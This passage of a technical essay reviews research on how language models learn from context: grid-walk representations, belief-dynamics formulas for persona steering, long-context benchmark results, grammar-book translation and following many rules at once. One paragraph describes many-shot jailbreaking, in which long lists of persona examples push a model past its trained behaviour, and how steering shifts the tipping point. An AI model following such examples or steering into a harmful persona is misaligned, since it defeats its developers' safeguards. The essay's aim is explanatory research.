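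The score is the total probability that the model assigns to valid next words. If the current word is "car" and its neighbours are "apple" and "bird", a model that assigns 30% to "apple" and 25% to "bird" scores 55%. Any increase in this probability raises the score, so there is no pass mark that could produce a jump. Even so, Llama's score rose slowly at first and then much faster once the context passed a certain length.

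The model's internal state also changed. As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 words of the walk and plotted the averages in two dimensions. With a long enough context, the words formed a rough copy of the grid, even though neighbours such as "apple" and "sand" are unrelated in their ordinary meanings.

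To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose three words lie in a row on the grid and each activation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy means that words close together on the grid have similar activations. The energy would be zero if all the words had identical activations, but Park and colleagues ruled this out because the words' activations remained distinct and the energy never reached zero.

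The energy reached its minimum shortly before the score began to rise rapidly. Four other models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first infers the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict.

In the abstract, they describe a "sudden re-organization" of the activations, but in the caption to the plots of energy and score, they write that the model "continuously develops task representation". Both descriptions could be accurate if the activations shift steadily and the score starts rising faster only once they have shifted far enough. In that case, the jump would be in the predictions, and an experimenter could anticipate it by monitoring the activations.

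Park and colleagues also checked whether simple copying could explain the curve. If a model were always right when the current word had appeared before, and the words came up at random, its score after l words on a graph of n words would be:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

On a grid of 25 words, this gives 34% after 10 words, 64% after 25 and 98% after 100. Neither this curve nor a version that requires two earlier appearances matched Llama's results. That is evidence against perfect copying, but a model could still copy weakly at first and more reliably after more repetitions.

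### Larger grids and later breakpoints

Park and colleagues located the change by fitting two straight lines to each curve and taking the point where the lines met as the breakpoint. The breakpoint came later on larger grids, following a power law in m, the number of words along each side. (The caption calls m the number of nodes, but an m × m grid has m² nodes. The claim still holds, because a power law in m is also a power law in m², with half the exponent.) The power law makes the breakpoint partly predictable, which most of the jumps in larger models were not.

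They suggest an explanation from percolation theory, which studies how networks become connected. When neighbouring points are linked at random, they form many small clusters at first. Past a critical share of links, one large cluster spans much of the network. If a model needs such a cluster before it can lay out the grid, its predictions would improve quickly once enough links had appeared in the text.

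Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Critical points are blurred in small networks, and they say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. The analogy is also hard to apply to the grids, because the program writes down a continuous walk, so the links that have appeared in the text always form one connected piece. Separate clusters could exist only if a link must appear several times before the model registers it.

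### A steady build-up of evidence

A model's behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* explains such changes with a formula in which evidence accumulates smoothly. In the main experiments, the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers to questions about personal views, all consistent with a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The score was the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so always giving the same answer would match the persona only half the time.

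Like the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues, this one has two hypotheses, here that the persona applies and that it doesn't. Before any examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona is b. The difference is that later examples add less to it than earlier ones, which the exponent 1 − α expresses:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

N is the number of examples and γ sets how much they count. Plotted against N^(1−α), the probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The two hypotheses are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, which happens at:

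N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, with b = −6, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the starting odds are about 400 to 1 against the persona, and N* is (6/0.5)² = 144.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | −3.8 | 2% |
| 36 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 100 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 144 | 0 | 50% |
| 196 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 324 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1,600 | 14.0 | over 99.9% |

An experimenter who stopped at 20 examples would miss the change. With 100 test questions, the model would give the persona's answer to about two, which looks like an occasional error. Extrapolating from the results up to that point would also underestimate the probability at 324 examples, which is 95% according to the formula. Between 10 and 20 examples, the probability rises by 1.1 points. If it kept rising by that amount for every 10 examples, it would reach 35% at 324 examples, or only 7% if it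 rose by that amount with each doubling.

The log-odds would give a better warning. By 20 examples they have moved from −6 to −3.8, more than a third of the way to zero. The usual way to check whether a jump comes from the scoring is to use a continuous score. Probability is already continuous, so the jump in this example passes that check, even though the evidence accumulates gradually. Experimenters should therefore record log-odds as well as probabilities.

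The formula's predictions for results left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predictions of N* had a correlation of 0.97. However, the omitted results came from different strengths of steering, not from longer contexts. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The correlations therefore don't show that the formula, fitted to results with up to 20 examples in the context, could predict the result at 300.

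Steering adds to b in the formula. In the worked example, raising b from −6 to −4 lowers N* from 144 to 64, and lowering b to −8 raises N* to 256. Near the crossover, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can therefore change the model's behaviour greatly. The paper presents this as a way to predict many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which a long list of examples gets a model to behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid.

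### How the horizontal axis changes the picture

How sharp the same curve looks depends on whether the number of examples is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. In the worked example, the probability rises by 1.1 points between 10 and 20 examples and by 48 points between 100 and 200. Both intervals are one doubling, so they have the same width on a logarithmic axis, and the second rise looks 44 times as steep. On a linear axis, the second interval is ten times as wide, so the second rise looks only about four times as steep.

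How abrupt the rise looks also depends on the range and scale of the axis. The rise from 10% to 90% takes place between about 58 and 269 examples. On a linear axis that ends at 324, it fills nearly two thirds of the width and looks gradual. On a linear axis that ends at 1,600, it fills 13% of the width and looks like a sudden jump near the left edge. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,600, the curve is nearly flat for more than half of the width before it rises.

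In the grid experiment, Park and colleagues define the slow and fast phases by slopes on a logarithmic axis. A score that rises by the same amount with every word can also show both phases on that axis. For example, a score that starts at 10% and rises by 0.08 percentage points per word would be about 11% after 10 words, 18% after 100 and 90% after 1,000. The copying formula gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it rises fastest at the very start.

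A change of slope on a logarithmic axis shows that extrapolating from short contexts, at a fixed gain per doubling, would greatly underestimate results for long ones. For someone deciding whether to test ten times as much context, this may be more useful than knowing whether learning speeds up from one word to the next. The change of slope isn't enough to show such a speedup, and a claim about a sudden change inside the model needs a curve that is also sharp on a linear axis.

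### When theory predicts a switch

Bayesian theory allows for both gradual and abrupt learning curves, which show how performance depends on the amount of data. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways for a model to use competing hypotheses. In model averaging, every hypothesis contributes to the prediction in proportion to its probability. In model selection, the model uses only the most probable one.

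Suppose a sequence of coin flips follows a pattern that takes 10 bits to describe. A common way to favour simple explanations is to give such a pattern a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰. A fair coin produces any given sequence of n flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so after n flips the odds of the pattern against chance are 2^(n−10). If the model averages over the two explanations, weighted by their probabilities, the weight on the pattern rises from 6% after six flips to 50% after ten and 94% after fourteen. If it instead selects the more probable explanation, it makes no use of the pattern until the tenth flip and relies on it completely afterwards.

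If the pattern takes 100 bits to describe, the rise from 6% to 94% happens between flips 96 and 104. A more complicated pattern takes over later, but the rise still takes eight flips, so it looks sharper relative to the whole sequence. This assumes that every flip counts fully. When later data count for less, as in the persona experiments, the rise is more gradual.

Bigelow and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 with repeating sequences of heads and tails. When asked whether a sequence came from a random process, GPT-3.5 went from a confident yes to a confident no as the sequence grew. When asked to continue a sequence, it switched from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. The first test is better evidence of an abrupt change because it involves a single answer. The second measures the probability of getting several flips in a row right, which can make a gradual change look sharper.

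They take the S-shaped curves as a sign of selection. But the persona formula produces an S-shaped curve by averaging, so the shape alone doesn't distinguish selection from averaging. Averaging results over many prompts makes the two even harder to tell apart. If every prompt caused a complete switch, but at a length that varied from prompt to prompt, and 80% of the switches fell between 58 and 269 examples, the average could look exactly like the curve in the worked example. The persona formula does describe averages over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues raise the related possibility that smooth curves for ordinary solved examples hide many sudden shifts.

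Theory predicts no jump when a model is estimating a quantity that can take any value, such as the coefficient in the earlier regression example. Jumps as data is added are therefore most likely when there are a few distinct explanations and the right one starts out improbable.

### Copying or inferring the structure

If Llama predicts the next word on the grid by copying, the fast phase is little evidence that it learns a structure. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, repeated the experiment with the 16-word grid and got a score of about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so induction heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier, always retrieve a valid answer.

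Arditi tested this by switching off some of the model's 1,024 attention heads, both induction heads and the previous-token heads that they rely on.

| Heads switched off | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 chosen at random from the other heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

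Turning off 32 induction heads cut the score by more than half, but the plot of the activations still resembled the grid. So the grid pattern alone isn't enough for good predictions. The pattern broke down when 32 previous-token heads were off.

Arditi proposes that the pattern is a by-product of previous-token heads. These heads mix some of each word's activations into those of the next word, which is always a neighbour on the grid. To show that mixing can be enough to produce the pattern, he gave each of the 16 words a random list of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists. After this single step, a two-dimensional plot showed a clear grid. But the mixing begins with the first few words of the walk, and the pattern in Llama appears only much later. Arditi does not explain this delay, which is what makes the experiment relevant to jumps.

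Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for evidence of both mechanisms by giving a model alternating stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportions, the activations showed both layouts at once, along separate directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that pure copying would have blended the two layouts.

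They then ran the model on a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word, and replaced the final word's activations in the ring run with those from the grid run. Doing this in the late layers almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed that word in the ring walk. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model inferred the grid's structure. Those links could have appeared in the grid run's 1,400 words, and its late-layer activations may already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

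In a second, more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it to new ring walks. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference, while random directions had almost no effect. It worked less well for links that had not appeared in the text, which suggests that copying still matters. Another of their measures does not support the inferred-structure account. The normalised energy should fall as the activations come to match the graph, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew. They conclude that the model copies and infers structure in parallel.

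Results from a harder version of the task are hard to explain by exact copying. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B walks over 16 hidden places, each of which produced one of four words at random. They left out some word pairs that neighbouring places could produce. After a long context, the model favoured these unseen pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen.

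The four words for each place belonged to one category, such as food or animals. The model might therefore have learned that animal words follow food words, which goes beyond exact copying but doesn't require a map of the grid. Hosseini and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed. In a simpler version with 36 words, the model's preference for valid neighbours grew with each increase in context length from 64 to 1,024 words, but five lengths are too few to locate a sharp change.

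Models trained for other tasks also combine methods. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, 2026) reports that transformers trained on algebra whose symbols change meaning develop both a head that copies answers and mechanisms that use algebraic rules. Evidence that a model copies therefore doesn't rule out that it also infers, and most of the 2026 evidence on the grid fits a mixture of the two.

### Structure that the model can't use

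Even if a model infers the grid, it may be unable to use it for anything except continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably predicted valid next words when the walk formed the beginning of their own reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, even though their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

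In a second test, the prompt contained the walk followed by solved examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid. The open models got about 40% right on the 16-word grid. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. The models could therefore learn the rule from the examples, but they couldn't reliably apply it to a layout they had to work out from the walk.

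Lengthening the walks to 1,500 words did not help the open models. At least up to that length, the extra context did not produce a second jump, from having a map to being able to use it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models they tested scored close to 100% when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but a higher score alone wouldn't show that a longer context caused the improvement.

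For an optimiser, this matters more than next-word prediction accuracy, because the optimiser has to use any pattern it finds to write something new. Continuing the list of past instructions would be closer to the part of the grid task that models do well.

### Is a switch a new ability?

The persona experiments were designed around behaviours that a capable model could already produce but was initially unlikely to show. The examples therefore changed which behaviour the model displayed, rather than giving it a new ability. If a single sentence describing the persona has the same effect as 144 examples, the model had the ability before it saw the examples.

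In the formula, too, examples can only raise the probability of a hypothesis that the model already represents and gives a nonzero probability. If the starting probability is zero, b is minus infinity and no number of examples is enough. A model might form a new hypothesis by combining familiar ideas in a way that its training text never did, but the formula doesn't explain how that would happen.

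The grid is a less clear case. Nobody could know which words are neighbours before reading the walk, so the model does gain information that its weights don't contain. But Llama had already learned during training how to use such information, whether by copying or by inferring a layout. Park and colleagues conclude that a longer context can unlock new capabilities. Their results support the narrower claim that a model can begin to use new information rather abruptly once it has enough of it.

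One way to test for a new ability is to state the missing information in a short prompt. If the model then succeeds, the longer context supplied information or selected a behaviour. If the model fails with the short prompt but succeeds with the long context, the case for a new ability is stronger. None of these experiments shows this. Lepori and colleagues found the reverse, that models did better when given the coordinates than when given the walk.

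A switch could still be valuable to an optimiser. Suppose the score depends on whether an instruction asks the model to check its answer, but the optimiser initially thinks shorter instructions do better. With the numbers from the worked example, it would give the right explanation a probability of 2% after 20 past attempts and 95% after 324. It might then start writing a different kind of instruction, though it could have done so from the start if someone had told it what mattered.

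Those numbers are optimistic because every persona example supported the same explanation. Past instructions have noisy scores, and many fit both explanations, so each attempt would provide less evidence. If γ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, N* would rise from 144 to 3,600, and the right explanation would have a probability of only 12% even after all 1,600 attempts.

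## What a longer context adds and what it costs

The persona formula has no penalty for length, since each added example only raises the odds a little more. Real models can get worse at using a prompt as it grows. How much worse depends partly on what "context length" means, because the phrase covers four quantities:

- the advertised context window;
- the trained length, the length of the texts that the model saw in training;
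- the filled length, the number of tokens in a particular prompt;
- the relevant information, the part of the prompt that bears on the answer.

Suppose a 2,000-token contract contains the answer to a question. Adding 98,000 tokens of unrelated contracts multiplies the filled length by 50 but doesn't change the other three quantities.

The length of text a model was trained on can matter more than its advertised context window. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts of 8K (about 8,000) tokens or more. With 128K-token prompts, which fill Llama 3.1's window, its 8-billion-parameter chat version scored 73% on tests of recall for facts stated in the prompt. ProLong, a Llama model of the same size that researchers had trained further on longer texts, scored 92%.

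### Why length alone can hurt

An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all n tokens)

Suppose only one token matters, and its attention score is 5 points higher than all the others. It gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much attention as any other token. That is 13% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, 1.5% in one of 10,000 and 0.15% in one of 100,000. To get half the attention in a context of n tokens, it needs a lead of about ln n, which is 6.9 points with 1,000 tokens and 13.8 with a million. Because the required lead grows only logarithmically, some designs, including Qwen's, compensate by multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to log n.

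Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, prove that log n is the right rate in a simplified transformer. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the scores by γ log n, and its behaviour depends on whether γ is below or above 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2:

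| γ | Attention to itself, 10,000 tokens | Attention to itself, 1 million tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | Attention spreads evenly, so all tokens move towards the same average |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | Threshold |
| 3 | 99% | 99.9% | Each token attends only to itself, so the layer changes almost nothing |

Neither extreme lets a model pick out the few relevant tokens it needs. In a version where some tokens are more alike than others, Chen and colleagues find a middle range of γ that does.

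The proof uses fixed weights instead of the ones a real attention layer learns, and it assumes that the similarities between tokens stay within a fixed range as the context grows. The log n rate depends on these assumptions, since a rival analysis that treats the scores as random puts the threshold at √(log n). The experiments use random vectors rather than text.

This phase transition occurs as the designer changes γ, not as a user lengthens the prompt. If the multiplier is fixed, the same equations predict a gradual decline. The context must grow about 81-fold for a token's attention to itself to fall from 90% to 10%. Dilution therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden collapse at a particular length.

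Performance also depends on where the relevant information appears in the prompt. *General Decision Models* (2026) grouped questions by the position of the supporting sentence in prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model that can only choose among given options) all did worst when the sentence was near the middle.

A third drawback is interference between similar items. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes MRCR as a test in which a model has to reproduce one of several near-identical items from a long artificial conversation, such as the second poem about tapirs. In tests by Yen and colleagues, lengthening the context from 8K to 128K tokens lowered the recall score of the chat version of Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 99%, and its score on a version of MRCR with four similar items from 91% to 63%. An optimisation history may resemble MRCR more than the recall tests,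 because many of its instructions differ by only a few words.

Models sometimes abandon a long task because they wrongly predict that the solution won't fit in the tokens available, a failure unrelated to attention. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) found that this accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures on puzzles, but only 11% of the later Sonnet 4.5's.

### Results from 2026

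In the first long-context tests, the model had to find a sentence, the "needle", hidden in unrelated text. RULER (2024) added harder versions, such as finding several needles at once. NoLiMa (2025) used questions that share few words with the needle, so that the model can't find it by matching words alone. All of these tests keep the task the same while the surrounding text grows.

Finding needles in a long prompt is now close to solved for the best models. On OpenAI's test with eight similar needles, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on prompts of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512K to 1 million, according to Simon Willison's weblog. The best models of early 2026 did much worse. On what seems to be the same test, CodingFleet, a company blog, reports 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 at a million tokens. It also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.9% at 128K–256K to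 26.3% at a million, but a table on the same page lists the 26.3% under a different Gemini model, so the figure needs checking.

Other tasks still get harder with length. *General Decision Models* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens. All of them did worse at 128K, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, partly because most of them more often made up answers about things the documents never mentioned.

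Yen and colleagues also tested two skills that go beyond finding facts. State tracking means following a series of changes, such as swaps of cups with balls underneath. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many cases, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games. The table shows each model's score for each skill, averaged over six tasks, in standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths.

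| Model | State tracking, 8K | 32K | 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.17 |

Pattern learning is the closer match to an optimiser's task. Of these four models, only GPT-5.6 Terra did better at it with 128K tokens than with 8K, although the longer prompts contain more cases to learn from and should make the task easier. Most of Terra's gain came by 32K. In one failure, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to predict market movements from a prompt full of solved examples. It found that the answer in the first two was the last number listed, applied that rule and did not use the other examples.

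These results may understate what the models can do, because Yen and colleagues used medium reasoning effort and told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

How well a model uses a long context also depends on how hard the task is. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that, on prompts of 128K tokens or more, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the basic versions of many tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. Finding a single fact in a million tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can analyse a million tokens of past attempts.

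In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through long conversations, cutting the context could improve Claude Sonnet 4's results, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens. For some models, showing only the best 20 past instructions may therefore be sensible even when all 1,600 would fit.

### Gradual decline or a breaking point

Most measured declines are gradual, and the clearest sudden drops come at the edge of the context window. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 lost only two points on recall between 8K and 64K tokens, then fell from 98% to 38% at 128K. Qwen3-8B declined steadily from 97% at 8K to 60% at 64K, then scored zero at 128K. Yen and colleagues warn that near-zero scores like this can occur when the prompt and answer together exceed the window. A drop with this cause reflects a limit of the setup rather than a sudden failure of the model's reasoning.

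*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) looks for a critical context length in a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its short prompts come from one reading test and its long prompts from another, so a sudden drop between them could reflect the change of test. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests learning from supplied material, has a milder form of this problem because its longer contexts also contain more to learn. GPT-5.1 held up best on the longest contexts, at 32K tokens and above, but solved only 16.2% of those tasks. This low score doesn't isolate the effect of length.

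Sudden improvements are rarer, and one of the steepest in the tests by Yen and colleagues is probably an artefact. In GraphWalks, models answer questions about the links in a network described in the prompt. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.2% with 64K tokens and 29.0% with 128K. But three other Qwen3 models also scored exactly 29.0% at 128K, and all four scored zero on recall at that length. Most likely none of them gave a usable answer, and empty replies counted as correct when the right answer was an empty list.

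In pattern learning, Gemma 4 12B had the largest average rise between neighbouring context lengths up to 128K, gaining 0.33 standard deviations between 32K and 64K. This is small, but a rise of two standard deviations on one of the six tasks, with no change on the other five, would produce the same average. So the averages show no general jump, but they can't rule out a jump on a single task.

### Learning a language from a book

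A longer context window can make a task possible because the necessary material now fits, without giving the model an ability it lacked. The best-known test case is Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia with almost no written texts. In earlier experiments, models with a grammar book and other reference materials in the prompt translated between English and Kalamang, but not as well as a person who didn't speak the language and had the same materials.

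In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
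|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A small set of translated sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the improvement comes from the book's translated examples, and that the explanations add only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang. That figure matches the gap between the whole book and a version of the sentences with word-by-word notes, which scored 33.7. The whole book scores 3.6 points higher than its translated examples as they stand.

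The explanations alone also roughly doubled the score obtained with no material, but the model may have benefited mainly from the vocabulary in them rather than from the grammar. A 9,000-token word list alone scored higher than the explanations in both directions (29.1 and 27.9).

Other results are more favourable to grammar. In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) report improvements from dictionaries and grammar books across 16 languages, but because they combined the two, it is harder to attribute the gains to the grammar. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) isolate the effect of grammar better in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They invented pairs of languages and gave models the formal rules and vocabulary that link them, with no translated sentences. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences.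 It also handled different word orders, which suggests that it applied the rules.

The two findings are compatible, since Aycock and colleagues gave a linguist's prose to a 2024 model and Petty and colleagues gave explicit rules to a stronger one. A newer model might get more from the Kalamang book, but success with formal rules doesn't prove that it would.

GPT-5 also did not need a long context to show this ability. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from dozens of rules to thousands. The drop may be so sharp partly because a translation counted only if every word was right. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated, which suggests that the larger vocabulary caused much of the trouble.

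The Kalamang result mainly depends on whether the book fits in the context window. The whole book is too long for Llama 3.1's window of 128,000 tokens, but fits in Gemini 1.5 Flash's window of a million. Gemini can translate about as well from 800 tokens of well-chosen sentences as from the whole book, so the larger window does not create the ability to translate. But if Gemini's window had started out too small for the book and then grown, a test that always used the whole book would have shown an abrupt rise in its translation score once the book fit.

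The same check for an optimiser would be to add only the most useful records to the original 20. Even if no short selection worked as well as all 1,600, that might only be because the useful information is spread across hundreds of records.

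## Following many instructions at once

Eighty rules of 15 tokens each total only 1,200 tokens, so if a model follows them badly, prompt length is unlikely to explain much of the problem.

Researchers score these tests both by the share of rules that the answers follow and by the share of answers that follow every rule. A model that breaks one of 20 rules in every answer scores 95% on the first measure and zero on the second. The chances of following each rule multiply, as they do for the tokens of an exact-match answer, so the second score can fall sharply as rules are added, without any sudden change in the model. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of 10 rules about 60% of the time and all of 80 less than 2% of the time.

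### Up to a dozen rules

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the same writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as including a keyword or using only lower-case letters. The rules in a prompt never conflicted, and a program checked whether each was followed. The share of answers that followed every rule fell as the number of rules grew. A formula fitted to the results for up to nine rules predicted the share at ten with an average error of only three percentage points.

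They also had GPT-4o judge the answers. The implied reliability in the table is the probability of following any single rule, calculated from the share of perfect answers by assuming that all rules are equally hard and that failures are independent.

| Rules | Checked by | Perfect answers | Implied reliability per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Program | 57.4% | 89% |
| 10 | Program | 21.3% | 86% |
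| 5 | GPT-4o | 81.5% | 96% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 65.7% | 96% |

The program's results showed that the models became slightly less reliable on each rule as the list grew. GPT-4o missed so many violations that the scores it gave did not show this decline.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on one to 12 rules. Many of her rules are harder, such as avoiding a common letter or making each sentence longer than the last. With k rules, the average share that the models followed was close to:

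72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added rule lowers the share by about 8% of its value. When fitted to results for up to eight rules, the formula predicted the results for nine to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 points. Perfect answers became less common much faster. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, gave perfect answers less than 50% of the time at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. The growing gap between the two measures results from multiplication. Vasileva calls it a phase transition, but her formula has no critical point.

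Multiplying the averages underestimates how often models follow every rule, though, because the averages combine very different models and rules. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of the rules and gave 5.7% perfect answers, whereas 0.41⁸ is only 0.08%. Suppose one model in ten follows each rule 95% of the time and the other nine follow each rule 35% of the time. Together they follow 41% of the rules but give 6.7% perfect answers, nearly all from the stronger model.

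Vasileva found that a model's breaking one rule was a weak predictor of its breaking another. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks several rules at once.

Failures can be much more strongly correlated in other tasks. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also asked vision models to select objects from a scene. The correlation there was 0.89, mostly because a model that misread the scene broke many rules at once. If a model misreads 20% of scenes and breaks every rule in those cases, but follows every rule otherwise, 80% of its answers are perfect whether there are two rules or 20. The multiplication argument for a collapse therefore holds only when failures are at least partly independent.

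### Why perfect answers vanish by 80 rules

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules. At 80 rules, Gemini Flash wrote three essays that followed every rule, one of the Qwen models wrote one, and the other three models wrote none. At 120 rules, no model wrote any. Neither the layout of the rules nor their place in the prompt changed this outcome.

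The results for Claude Sonnet 5 show how much of the collapse is explained by multiplication. The third column shows what the results would be if the model's reliability on each rule had stayed at its starting level.

| Rules | Perfect essays | Expected if reliability stayed at 99.4% | Implied reliability per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% | 96.5% |
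| 80 | 0% | 60% | Probably 95% or less |

If its reliability on each rule had stayed constant, Sonnet 5 would have written perfect essays more than half the time at 80 rules. The model did get worse at each rule, but the implied failure rate per rule rose gradually, from 0.6% to 1.4% to 3.5%. If it reached 8% at 80 rules, only about one essay in 800 would be perfect, so finding no perfect essays among 160 would be unsurprising. Eliav describes the result as a hard floor rather than a gradual decline towards zero, but 160 essays are too few to distinguish the two.

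The implied reliabilities are rough because the rules are not equally hard. Eliav considers the five permanent rules harder than the word rules, and they make up half the list at 10 rules but only 3% at 160, so the average rule should get easier as the list grows. But the required words all have to fit into an essay with a limited word count, which may make the word rules harder as more are added.

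### What a capacity of 37 rules means

A figure like 80 can be read as the number of rules a model can follow before it fails. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured such a limit for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its rules are very simple. Each one requires the model to replace a particular word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can check every replacement. The experiment covered 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests.

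Kutomanov defines capacity as the number of rules at which the model makes a given share of the replacements correctly. At 95%, capacity was 37 or 38 rules. It fell to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing, so accuracy depends on how much work each rule creates as well as on the number of rules.

This capacity is a point on a smooth curve, and a standard lower than 95% would give a higher number. GPT-4o mini still makes mistakes at its capacity of 37 rules. The average request had about 217 replacements, so a model that gets 95% right would get about 11 wrong, and a perfect answer would be extremely unlikely.

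### From 500 keywords to 5,000

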